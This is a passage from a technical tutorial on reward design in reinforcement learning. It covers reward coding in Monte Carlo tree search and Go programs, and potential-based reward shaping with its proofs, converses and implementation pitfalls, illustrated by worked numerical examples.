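Normalising corrects for reward units but keeps the relative distances between outcomes. Joppen and Fürnkranz illustrate their effect with a platform game in which an agent must jump over deadly gaps to make progress. Standing still is safe but achieves nothing, and tree search often chooses it because the few samples that end in death lower the average reward for jumping. Other researchers have called this behaviour "cowardly".

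Suppose an agent can stand still, which is worth 0.5, or jump a gap, where failure means death and is worth 0. If it plays well after take-off, it clears the gap 90% of the time. The search follows each jump with random moves, so only 60% of its samples succeed. If the designer sets the reward for a successful jump to 0.7, the average for jumping is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the agent stands still. If the reward is 0.9, the average is 0.54 and the agent jumps. Jumping is optimal in both cases, because with good play its value would be 0.63 or 0.81. A longer search might find this as its choice of later moves improved, but a short one relies on the averages from random play.

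If the true success rate were 60%, the optimal action itself would differ between the two codings, and the designer would have to decide how to weigh progress against death.

MIXMAX is meant to make the search take more risks by mixing the average result with the best one seen so far. With a weight of 0.25 on the best result and success coded as 0.7, jumping is worth 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.42 = 0.49, slightly less than standing still. A weight of 0.3 would make jumping worth more. Joppen and Fürnkranz point out that one lucky survival can make a generally deadly action look attractive, and that this bonus does not shrink as the deaths accumulate.

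### Searching with rankings

If the numerical differences between rewards cause problems, a search could use only the order of the rewards. In *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2018) built a version of MCTS that compares pairs of trajectories. At each node it selects two actions, follows both, and records which led to the better result. Because the search splits in two at each node, one iteration through ten levels can require 512 trajectories, while ordinary MCTS needs one.

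They compared preference-based MCTS with ordinary MCTS on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 grid. Both searches used the same estimate of the distance to the solution, but the preference-based one received only better-or-worse comparisons. Discarding the distances did little harm on this puzzle. With the best settings, ordinary MCTS did somewhat better up to about 1,000 simulated moves per decision, and the preference-based search was usually slightly ahead beyond that. The preference-based search's win rate also fell less when the settings were poor, although with untuned settings it improved more slowly at large budgets.

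Ordinal MCTS, which Joppen and Fürnkranz developed next, avoids the doubling by storing past results and comparing new ones with them. It replaces an action's average return with its Borda score, named after a voting method. For two actions a and b,

Pr(a ≻ b) = Pr(Xₐ > X_b) + ½ Pr(Xₐ = X_b)

where Xₐ and X_b are random results from each. The Borda score B(a) is the average of Pr(a ≻ b) over all the other actions b available at the node. The search then selects the action with the highest

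B(a) + c √( ln n / n(a) ).

B(a) always lies between 0 and 1, so the reward scale has no effect on the bonus. In the platform game, a sampled jump beats standing still 60% of the time, so jumping scores 0.6 and standing still scores 0.4, whether success is coded as 0.7, 0.9 or a million.

Ranking can also favour the safer action. In another of Joppen and Fürnkranz's examples, one action has returned 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and another 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. Ordinary MCTS rates the first higher because its average is 0.4, against 0.3 for the second. Ordinal MCTS rates the second higher because its return is larger in two-thirds of the pairwise comparisons. If the numbers are sums of money, the average is probably the better guide.

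The Borda score also depends on which other actions are available. Suppose the agent in the platform game can also step backwards, which is always slightly worse than standing still but better than death. Jumping beats each alternative 60% of the time, so it still scores 0.6. Standing still beats jumping 40% of the time and stepping backwards every time, so its score rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Adding an action the agent would never use has made it stand still instead of jumping. A designer who uses rankings to avoid setting arbitrary reward values therefore also has to check the list of actions.

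Joppen and Fürnkranz tested the method on seven video games, with budgets of 250, 500, 1,000 and 10,000 calls to the game simulator per move. For each search method, they tried 36 combinations of exploration constant and rollout length, played 40 games with each, and kept the best one for each video game and budget. Ordinary MCTS needs numerical rewards, so they scored a loss from 0 to 1/3, an unfinished game from 1/3 to 2/3 and a win from 2/3 to 1, with the game score setting the position within each third.

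| Method | Average rank over 28 tests (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Ordinal MCTS | 1.6 |
| Ordinary MCTS | 2.5 |
| YOLOBOT, a specialised competition agent | 2.6 |
| Preference-based MCTS | 3.5 |
| MIXMAX | 4.7 |

Ordinal MCTS's advantage over ordinary MCTS was statistically significant at the 99% level. In Whackamole, where the player collects mushrooms and avoids a cat, both methods won every game at the largest budget, but ordinal MCTS averaged 72.5 points and ordinary MCTS 44.4. In Chase, ordinal MCTS won 87.5% of games and ordinary MCTS 80%. Ordinal MCTS did worse in some other cases, such as Zelda at 500 calls, where it won 62.5% of games and ordinary MCTS won 75%. Each result comes from 40 games, so win-rate gaps of this size could be due to chance, and the average ranks are better evidence.

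The comparison also depends on the numerical coding. Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge that ordinary MCTS would probably have done better with a different coding. Fitting all winning scores into a third of the range may have made it harder for the search to distinguish a good win from a poor one. In an earlier version of the study, normalising the rewards at each node made little difference, though the rewards already lay between 0 and 1 and the constant was tuned for every test. Updating the Borda score took 3 to 20 times as long as updating an average, and a budget measured in simulator calls does not include this extra time.

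More recent work uses rankings to search over language models' solutions to mathematics problems. *LLaMA-Berry* (2024) scores candidate solutions in the tree with a form of Borda count. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares a reward model trained to predict numerical search values with one trained on preferences derived from the same values. It reports better results with the preferences, but used only one search seed per method.

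### When ranking is not enough

Joppen and Fürnkranz's hierarchical version of the method compares actions in stages to rule out treatments like the one that kills 49% of patients. The first stage considers only whether patients live or die, and uses a statistical test to remove any treatment with significantly worse survival than the best one. The next stage ranks the remaining treatments by the patients' wellbeing.

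One experiment compared the hierarchical method with simple ranking and UCB, the numerical bandit rule on which UCT is based, on a single repeated choice without a search tree. One treatment killed 20% of patients and fully cured the others, giving them a wellbeing of 1. Another killed 80% and cured 20%. Doing nothing gave a wellbeing of 0.6, and a mild treatment gave 0.7. At its best setting for avoiding deaths, the hierarchical method caused an average of 2.4 deaths over 500 choices, compared with about 40 for simple ranking and 42 for UCB.

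However, UCB received a reward of 0 for a death, which makes the 20%-fatal treatment worth 0.8 and the mild one 0.7. Any value for death below −0.5 would have made the mild treatment better on average, so the result partly reflects how death was coded. The hierarchical method also has settings that must be chosen, such as the threshold for a significant difference. The risk it accepts depends partly on how long it runs, because with more samples the statistical test can detect smaller differences in death rates. Eventually the method will reject a treatment with a tiny extra risk, however many people it cures.

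### Winning margins in Go

In Go, two players compete to control the larger part of a board, and the margin of victory does not matter. Programs therefore usually score a win as 1 and a loss as 0 or −1. But when a program is far ahead, it wins nearly all its simulations whatever it plays, so the averages for strong and weak moves are almost equal. *SAI* (2019) describes this by modelling the chance of winning as an S-shaped function of the lead in points. If, for example, that function is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2x)) for a lead of x points, an extra point adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of winning in an even game but only 0.05 percentage points at a lead of 30. The gain in average reward from a move worth one more point is therefore about 100 times smaller, as in the last row of the UCT table.

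Slack moves are harmful because the simulations are inaccurate. Baudiš (2011), in *MCTS with Information Sharing*, explains that a program with a large lead may let it shrink and then lose because its simulations misjudge a position. When far behind, the program tends to choose moves whose refutations its simulations miss but a competent opponent easily finds. Both problems are common in handicap games, where the weaker player starts with up to nine extra stones on the board.

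Maximising the average score instead can make the search choose a likely loss over a certain win. A move with a 10% chance of winning by 100 points and a 90% chance of losing by 5 has an average margin of 5.5 points, so the search would choose it over a certain win by half a point.

Baudiš's program, Pachi, kept the win-or-loss reward but used "dynamic komi" to change what counted as a win, only during the search. Komi is the number of points that White receives for moving second, typically 7.5. Pachi added imaginary points to its opponent's score when Pachi was ahead, or to its own when it was behind, to make the simulated games closer.

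In the simplest version, the adjustment starts at 7 points per handicap stone and falls steadily to zero by move 200. With six stones, it is 42 points at the start and 21 at move 100. A more flexible version uses this schedule for the first 20 moves, then aims to keep the program's estimated chance of winning between 45% and 50%. The program gives the opponent another point when the estimate is above 50% and takes one back when it is below 45%. If an adjustment in the opponent's favour pushes the estimate below 45%, the program never gives that many points again. It also gives itself at most 30 points, and none in the last 5% of the game.

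In even games against an unmodified copy of Pachi, the flexible version won 54.2% (±3.4) with 3.6 minutes of thinking time per game and 59.4% (±3.2) with 20 minutes. Against another program, GNU Go, it won 29.0%, which was not significantly different from the unmodified version's 27.3%. A version that adjusted komi by the average simulated score won only 46% (±2) against the unmodified copy. The gains were clearer in handicap games, where both the fixed schedule and the flexible version helped when Pachi received the extra stones, but only the flexible version helped when Pachi gave them.

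KataGo, a later Go program, adds a reward for the score itself. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives its total reward for a final lead of x points as

sign(x) + k · (2/π) arctan( (x − x₀) / b )

where sign(x) is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, b is the width of the board, and k is 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. At the start of each search, the program sets x₀ to the score it expects, which keeps the curve steepest around the likely results. The arctangent levels off further away and so works like a gentle form of clipping. On a 19 × 19 board with k = 0.4, finishing 10 points above the expected score adds about 0.12, while finishing 100 points above it adds only 0.35.

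A win is worth 2 more than a loss, so the first 10 extra points are worth as much as about 6 percentage points of winning chance. Wu added the term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps, where the margin also matters. KataGo's main training run reached superhuman strength with the term included, but the run combined many other improvements, so it does not isolate the term's effect. For a program meant only to win as often as possible, 6 percentage points would be a lot to give up for a larger margin.

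## Shaping rewards that leave the optimal policy unchanged

KataGo's score term is meant to change what counts as a good result. A term that a designer adds only to speed up the calculation can also unintentionally change which behaviour is optimal.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

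In a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Toryn Klassen illustrates the fault with four states in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Each step gives a reward of −1, the step into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward from one state to the next. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back gives a total of 1. The agent can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

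We can fix this by taking back the bonus when the agent loses the progress that earned it. To do so, we give the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, give the goal a potential of 9, and add the change in potential to each step's reward.

| | No shaping | Forward bonus of 3 | Potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
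| First state straight to goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Same trip with one step back and forward again | 95 | 107 | 104 |

Potentials make forward steps as attractive as the bonus did, but the cycle still lowers the return by 2, as it did before shaping. Shaping adds 9 to every trip from the first state to the goal, whatever route the agent takes, so the direct trip's return is still 2 higher than that of the trip with one step back.

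Discounting can hide the fault in the simple bonus. From the last state before the goal, going back and forward forever is worth (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99 this is about 49, so the agent takes the 100 for reaching the goal. At γ = 0.999 it is about 499, so the agent never finishes, and testing the bonus at γ = 0.99 would not have revealed this.

### The theorem

A shaping reward F is potential-based if there is a function Φ that assigns a number to each state such that

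F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for every transition. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding such an F to any reward function R leaves the set of optimal policies the same, whatever the transition probabilities. The discount factor in F has to be the one the agent uses.

For γ below 1, the proof needs Φ to be bounded. For γ = 1, it assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state, where no more rewards arrive, and that this state has a potential of zero. In the example, subtracting 9 from all five potentials would set the goal's to zero without changing any shaping reward. (The example does allow endless cycling, but with or without the potentials its return is minus infinity.)

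According to Mahajan's course notes, also titled *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in operations research in 1975 and called it the transformation method. Porteus's paper, *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains*, considers ways to convert a decision process into an equivalent one that may be easier to solve.

### Proof by adding up a trajectory

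The shortest proof adds up the shaping rewards along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The terms in Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, and so on down the line. Only the two ends are left:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the trajectory goes on forever, γᵀ shrinks to zero and takes the first term with it. If the trajectory stops at an end state, Φ(s_T) is zero. In both cases the shaped return is

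G' = G − Φ(s₀).

The agent does not choose its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount. The policy with the highest expected return before shaping therefore still has the highest expected return afterward.

This argument is sometimes summarised as "a cycle earns no shaping reward", which is true only without discounting. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single transitions around a cycle can each earn a positive shaping reward. Suppose γ = 0.99 and an agent stands still in a state with a potential of −10. Each step earns it −9.9 + 10 = 0.1, and over an infinite future these discounted rewards add up to 0.1/0.01 = 10. An agent that moves straight to an end state, with potential 0, receives 0 + 10 = 10 at once, so standing still earns no more shaping reward than finishing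 immediately.

### Proof from the Bellman equation

The second proof takes a little more algebra but also gives the new value of every action. Start from the Bellman equation for the original reward:

Q∗(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) [ R(s, a, s') + γ max over a' of Q∗(s', a') ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the brackets, add γΦ(s') and subtract it again:

Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ P(s' | s, a) [ R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max over a' of (Q∗(s', a') − Φ(s')) ]

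The subtracted Φ(s') can go inside the maximum because it is the same for every action a'. The first three terms in the brackets are now R + F, the shaped reward. If we write Q'(s, a) for Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s), the line becomes

Q'(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) [ R(s, a, s') + F(s, a, s') + γ max over a' of Q'(s', a') ],

which is the Bellman equation for the shaped problem. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards this equation has only one solution, so Q' holds the optimal action values under shaping. All actions in state s have lost the same amount, Φ(s), and the best of them is still the best.

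The robot at the gap provides a check. Its original values at A were 7.55 for the detour and 7.0 for the jump, with γ = 0.95. Set Φ(A) = 5, Φ(B) = 9 and zero for the goal and the pit. The step from B to the goal now earns 9 − 9 = 0, so B is worth 0. At A,

Q'(A, detour) = −1 + 0.95 × 9 − 5 + 0.95 × 0 = 2.55

Q'(A, jump) = 7.0 − 5 = 2.0

Both have fallen by 5, and the detour still leads by 0.55.

Earlier, the designer got a robot with one step of lookahead to take the detour by adding a plain bonus of 8.5 to the step from A to B. The potentials also make this robot take the detour, since after one step it already compares 2.55 for the detour with 2.0 for the jump. If the designer later reduces the pit penalty to 2, jumping becomes optimal, with a value of 7.8. The plain bonus raises the detour's value to 16.05, so a robot that plans the whole trip takes the wrong route. With the potentials,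 the detour is worth 2.55 and the jump 2.8, so that robot jumps.

### Near-optimal policies and learning speed

If we replace the maximum in the second proof with the action that a fixed policy takes, the same steps give Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) for that policy. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both the optimal value and the policy's value, so the gap between them stays the same. A policy whose value is within 0.1 of optimal under the shaped reward is therefore within 0.1 of optimal under the original reward. This matters because planners and learning algorithms seldom find an exactly optimal policy.

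Potential-based shaping preserves the differences between policies' returns but not their ratios. Without shaping, jumping earns the robot 7.0 out of a possible 7.55, or 93%. With the potentials, it earns 2.0 out of 2.55, or 78%, although the loss is 0.55 in both cases. A stopping rule such as "accept any policy within 5% of the best" can therefore give different results before and after shaping.

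The theorem also does not guarantee that an algorithm will find the optimal policy quickly. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for example by steering exploration away from the useful part of the state space. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives a worked example in which an agent has to reach a goal and avoid lava. Reaching the goal or the lava ends the episode. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the greatest possible distance, and is zero once the episode ends. Halfway to the goal, a step in the right direction earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12, while a step into the lava earns 0.5 because the potential rises from −0.5 to zero.

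The discounted shaping rewards over a whole episode add up to the same total whether the agent falls into the lava or reaches the goal, so only the task's own reward distinguishes the two outcomes. An agent will avoid the lava once it has learned the full consequences of its actions, but it could walk into the lava if it has learned only the reward for the next step.

Planners with short lookahead have the same weakness. In the version of the gap with a pit penalty of 2, a robot that looks one step ahead correctly jumps, because jumping is worth 7.8 and the step to B is worth −1. If the designer sets Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 20, the step to B appears to be worth −1 + 19 = 18, and the robot takes the detour. A second step of lookahead would include the 20 in potential subtracted on leaving B, which brings the detour's value back to 7.55.

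### Why no other added term is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If F is not potential-based, then there are some transition probabilities and some reward function R for which adding F fails to preserve the optimal policy. Such an F may still be harmless in other problems, including the designer's own.

In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) explain the result with an analogy from physics. Ignoring friction, the energy needed to carry a weight up a hill depends only on the heights of the start and end points, not on the path. With potential-based shaping, the discounted total of F along a trajectory likewise depends only on the potential of the first state and the discounted potential of the last. Conversely, they prove that for γ below 1, if all infinite trajectories from the same state collect the same discounted total of F, then F must come from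 a potential.

Shaping rewards that come from a potential add up to the same total on any two two-step routes with the same start and end. Jenner and colleagues call such a pair of routes a diamond, and it is the simplest place to look for a violation. Suppose a robot in a grid earns a bonus of 1 for entering a marked cell. It can reach the cell diagonally up and to the right by going up and then right, through the marked cell, or by going right and then up, avoiding it. The first route earns a shaping total of 1 and the second earns 0, so no potential can produce this bonus.

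The bonus then does harm in a problem where the two routes are the robot's only choice, everything after the shared end point is the same, and the real rewards make the unmarked route better by 0.5. Adding the bonus makes the marked route better by 0.5 instead. The same construction works for any difference between the two totals, however small, if the real advantage is set to half that difference. When no transitions can be ruled out in advance, every discounted F that is not potential-based has a diamond with unequal totals somewhere, so such a problem can always be constructed, though this takes some extra care where the states in the diamond coincide.

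To keep an incentive to enter the marked cell, the designer could give it a potential of 1 and every other cell a potential of 0. At γ = 0.9, the shaping reward is 0.9 for entering the cell and −1 for leaving it on the next step. The discounted total for passing through the cell is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, the same as for going around it.

If the agent can reverse every move, it is enough to test trips to a neighbouring state and straight back. Let c(s) be the discounted shaping total of such a trip from s. If it is the same for every neighbour, and this holds in every state, then F is potential-based. To see why, take two neighbours s and t, and let x be the shaping reward for moving from s to t and y the reward for moving back. Then

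x + γy = c(s) and y + γx = c(t).

Solving for x gives

x = [ c(s) − γc(t) ] / (1 − γ²),

which is γΦ(t) − Φ(s) with Φ(s) = −c(s)/(1 − γ²). The bonus of 3 for forward steps fails this test. At γ = 0.9, going forward and back from a middle state collects 3, while going back and then forward collects 2.7. A constant added to every reward in an endless task passes, and corresponds to a potential of minus the constant divided by 1 − γ.

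The original converse assumes that designers know nothing about the environment, so that any action might lead from any state to any other. Designers usually know something, and Jenner and colleagues prove the converse under a weaker assumption. They require only that, where two different next states are possible, two different actions could lead to them. Potential-based terms are therefore still the only ones that are safe for every reward function when, for example, the designer knows that a robot moves in a grid and cannot teleport, and is unsure only about the positions of the walls and the reliability of the motors.

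### Harmless changes in a known environment

In a single problem with known rewards and probabilities, many added terms that are not potential-based also leave the optimal policy unchanged. At the gap, with the original rewards, the detour is worth 0.55 more than jumping. Adding 0.5 to the reward for jumping therefore keeps the detour optimal, while adding 0.6 makes jumping optimal. Subtracting any amount from the reward for jumping is also harmless with the original rewards. But if the designer later reduces the pit penalty to 2, jumping is worth 0.25 more than the detour, and a leftover deduction of 1 would make the robot take the detour.

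An added term can even leave the optimal policies unchanged under all transition probabilities for one particular reward function. For example, adding F = R doubles every reward, which never changes which policies are optimal, although R is not usually potential-based. If the designer then replaces R with a different reward and keeps the old F, adding F may change which policies are optimal for the new reward.

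A shaping term that is not potential-based needs a separate check whenever the rewards or the environment change, and the check requires some knowledge of the optimal values. This also applies to rewards written by language models. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) tests such rewards, which are not potential-based and may include components such as penalties for stagnation. It treats repeated bonuses as more dangerous than a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone, because an agent can prolong the episode to keep collecting them.

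A one-time bonus can still change the optimal policy. With R = 50 and C = 50, the delivery robot's short route was worth 41 and its safe route 40. A bonus of 2 for passing a checkpoint on the safe route would make that route optimal.

### The full set of safe changes

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies every change to a reward function that preserves the optimal policies in a given environment. The paper studies how much an algorithm can learn about a person's reward function from behaviour or stated preferences. If two reward functions have the same optimal policies, an algorithm cannot tell them apart by watching someone act optimally. Designers can use the same results to see how much they can change a reward without changing the optimal policies.

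Besides potential-based shaping, two simple changes leave the optimal policies unchanged. The first is multiplying every reward by the same positive number, although this can change how UCT searches, as the previous section showed. The second is moving reward between an action's possible next states while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S'-redistribution, after the usual symbol for the next state.

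The jump over the gap earns a reward of 9 if it succeeds and −11 if it fails, including the step cost. With a 90% chance of success, its expected reward is 7. The designer could instead give a reward of 7 for every jump, whether or not the robot clears the gap, without changing any policy's value. A planner that samples outcomes might benefit, because the sampled reward for the jump would no longer vary.

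However, the flat reward of 7 is correct only at a 90% success rate. If better motors raise the rate to 99%, the original rewards make the jump worth 8.8, which is more than the detour's 7.55. The flat reward still values the jump at 7, so the robot keeps taking the detour. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every action whose transition probabilities have changed, a redistributed reward can have any expected value under the new probabilities. If the probabilities have changed for every action, it can make any policy look optimal. Anyone who sets rewards in a simulator and then uses them on a real machine runs this risk. Scaling and potential-based shaping avoid it because neither depends on the transition probabilities.

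The complete class is larger. A new reward R' has the same optimal policies as R in a given environment exactly when there is a function Ψ of the state such that

Σ P(s' | s, a) [ R'(s, a, s') + γΨ(s') ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality if and only if a is an optimal action under R. Here Ψ is the optimal value function of the new problem. The condition is the Bellman equation in another form: an action that was optimal must achieve the value Ψ(s), and every other action must fall short of it. As *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the idea, one can pick any new value function and then adjust the rewards in any way that respects it and keeps the same best actions.

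Each of the simpler changes corresponds to a choice of Ψ. Potential-based shaping gives V∗ − Φ, multiplication by k gives kV∗, and redistribution leaves V∗ unchanged. A more extreme choice is Ψ = 0 everywhere, which makes the new reward 0 for every optimal action and, say, −1 for every other. This is about as helpful as a reward can be, since a planner needs to look only one step ahead, but the designer must already know the optimal action in every state. Most rewards in the class have the same problem. Potential-based shaping is useful because it preserves the optimal policy without requiring the designer to know the solution, although a good guess at the values makes it more helpful.

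Changing the rewards can change the optimal policy even if their order and signs stay the same. For example, a designer might compress large rewards by replacing each one with the square root of its magnitude and keeping its sign. At the gap, the rewards 9, −11 and −1 become 3, −3.32 and −1. The jump is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3.32 = 2.37 and the detour −1 + 0.95 × 3 = 1.85, so the robot jumps, although the detour was optimal under the original rewards.

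### Keeping the ranking of all policies

A change of reward can preserve the best policy but change the order of the others. Skalse and colleagues observe that preserving the whole order may be prudent when an algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best policy, but they left open which changes do so. Skalse and Abate later answered that question, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates their result. For a given environment and discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of potential-based shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

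| Change to the reward | Keeps the optimal policies | Keeps the ranking of all policies | Still safe if the transition probabilities change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | yes | yes | yes |
| Positive scaling | yes | yes | yes |
| S'-redistribution | yes | yes | not in general |
| Other changes in the full class | yes | no | not in general |

Suppose the robot at the gap can also give up, which ends the trip with a reward of 0. The detour is worth 7.55 and the jump 7.0. A designer who worries about falls adds a penalty of 20 for jumping. The detour is still optimal, but the jump is now worth −13 and ranks below giving up.

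If the planner runs out of time before it finds the detour, it has to choose between jumping and giving up. It would jump under the original rewards, for an expected return of 7.0, but with the penalty it gives up and earns nothing. Shaping with Φ(A) = 5 and Φ(B) = 9 gives values of 2.55 for the detour, 2.0 for jumping and −5 for giving up, so a planner that misses the detour still jumps.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that potential-based shaping keeps the ranking of policies because it changes every policy's value by the same amount. If the starting state is random, that amount is minus the average potential of the possible starting states, which again does not depend on the policy. Jenner and colleagues show that any addition to the reward that preserves the optimal policies for every reward function also preserves the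 whole ranking. The penalty for jumping kept the detour optimal only because of the particular rewards at this gap. With a pit penalty of 2, it would have changed the best policy too.

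## Conditions the shaping guarantee depends on

A shaping term with the right formula can still change the optimal policy if the program mishandles the end of a trajectory, the discount factor or a changing potential. The proof that sums the shaping rewards along a trajectory also gives a test for these mistakes. The shaping rewards along any finished trajectory, discounted as the algorithm discounts them, should add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, whatever the agent did. If two trajectories from the same starting state give different totals, the difference acts as an extra reward for one of them.

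### Give every end state a potential of zero

Suppose a robot starts in a state with a potential of 0 and can leave through exit A for a reward of 10 or exit B for a reward of 8. The designer has given A a potential of 0 and B a potential of 5. Without discounting, shaping adds 5 to the reward for leaving through B, raising it to 13, so the robot chooses B even though A has the higher original reward.

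Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the size of the error. If a trajectory stops in state s_N after N steps, its shaped return is

G' = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot change the last term, but its actions determine where the trajectory ends, so the middle term can favour one ending over another. In Grześ's example, two exits give rewards of 0 and 100 and have potentials of 1,000 and 10, respectively. The agent prefers the exit with zero reward when 1,000γ exceeds 100 + 10γ, which holds for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

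Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward on the final step to zero, but this does not solve the problem. Suppose exit B opens off a corridor with a potential of 5, and exit A off a corridor with a potential of 0. The robot earns 5 for entering B's corridor, and with no shaping reward on the final step, nothing cancels that 5, so B again appears to be worth 13. If the exit itself has a potential of zero, the shaping reward on the final step is 0 − 5 = −5, which cancels the 5 and makes the total correct.

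The rule covers every way a trajectory can end, including crashes and time limits. If the designer stops each trajectory after 100 steps, any state might be the last one. Grześ sets the potential to zero for whichever state the trajectory stops in, and allows the same state to keep its usual potential when the agent only passes through it. (Cutting off a search tree at a fixed depth leaves a similar term behind, but there the task itself has not ended.)

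The usual symptom is an agent that heads for endings with high potentials while its return under the original rewards falls. The mistake is harder to notice when it discourages something the designer also dislikes. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, it is zero at the goal, but a pit three cells away has a potential of −3. Leaving that value in place adds as much as 3 to the penalty for falling in, so the robot avoids pits more than its original rewards warrant.

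### Use the same discount factor as the algorithm

An easy slip is to use the plain difference Φ(s') − Φ(s) in a discounted task. If the shaping term uses some factor δ other than the algorithm's γ, we can split it into two parts:

δΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (δ − γ)Φ(s').

The part in brackets is harmless. The rest is an extra reward for every arrival in s', in proportion to its potential.

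An agent with discount factor γ = 0.99 is in a state with potential 100, where it can either finish the task for a reward of 50, ending at potential 0, or wait for no reward. If shaping adds the next state's potential minus the current one, finishing earns 50 − 100 = −50 and waiting earns 0 on every step, so the agent waits forever. If shaping first multiplies the next state's potential by γ, each step of waiting earns 99 − 100 = −1, and waiting forever earns a discounted total of −100. Finishing is then better by 50, as it was before shaping.

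If an agent stays in promising states without finishing the task, the discount factor in its shaping term may be too large. If the factor is too small, the agent loses a little reward each time it enters a state with high potential, so it tends to avoid the states the designer meant to encourage. Negative potentials reverse both effects.

The mismatch can arise when someone tunes γ without updating the shaping term. It can also arise in planning, because a tree search that averages undiscounted totals needs γ = 1 in its shaping term, even if the designer specified the task with γ = 0.99.

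### Subtract the same potential that was added on arrival

A designer may want the potentials to improve as the program learns about the task. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that the optimal policy stays the same if the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t' is the time at which it arrived in s'. The terms cancel as they do for a fixed potential, because the value subtracted on leaving a state is the one added on entering it. The shaped return is G − Φ(s₀, t₀).

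If potentials change during learning, a program breaks the guarantee by looking up the potentials of both the old and new states at the time of the step. Suppose there is no discounting, a state's potential is 4 when the agent arrives, and an update lowers it to 1 before the agent leaves. The agent gains 4 on arrival and loses only 1 on leaving, for a net gain of 3. This rewards the agent for visiting states whose potentials are about to fall, which are often the ones the program first overrated. The program can prevent this by storing the 4 and subtracting it at the next step.

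Devlin and Kudenko show that an agent can converge even if the shaping potentials have not, and they tested this with random potentials that never converged. Some earlier researchers had argued that the potentials must converge first.

Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, with a fixed potential, a Q-learning agent behaves exactly like an unshaped agent whose estimates start Φ(s) higher in each state, provided both choose actions by the differences between their estimates. This equivalence fails if the potential changes during learning, because the starting estimates cannot include later revisions. A designer can therefore use a changing potential to keep steering exploration, which starting values alone cannot do.

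Common practices in large learning systems can also disrupt the cancellation. Many systems rescale rewards by a running estimate of their typical size. If the multiplier falls from 1 to 0.5 between arriving at a state and leaving it, a potential of 4 adds 4 on arrival but subtracts only 2 on departure. Many systems also store old transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, so a stored shaping reward may reflect a potential that the program has since revised. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* examines when the guarantees survive replay buffers, reward normalisation and learned value estimates. It describes the relationship between the reward's rate of change and the learner's stability as unresolved.

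### Add action-dependent potentials back before choosing

People often find it easier to recommend actions than to rate states. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to pairs of states and actions, with the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a),

where a' is the agent's next action. Adding up a trajectory now leaves −Φ(s, a), which depends on the first action, so shaping no longer lowers every action's value by the same amount. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, give the rule that corrects for this: the agent must choose the action with the highest Q'(s, a) + Φ(s, a), where Q' is the value it has learned from the shaped rewards.

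At the gap, the detour was worth 7.55 and the jump 7.0. Suppose the designer recommends the detour by giving it a potential of 2 at A and the jump a potential of 0. Once learning has settled, the shaped values are 5.55 for the detour and 7.0 for the jump. An agent that picks the action with the higher shaped value will jump, but one that first adds the potentials back compares 7.55 with 7.0 and takes the detour.

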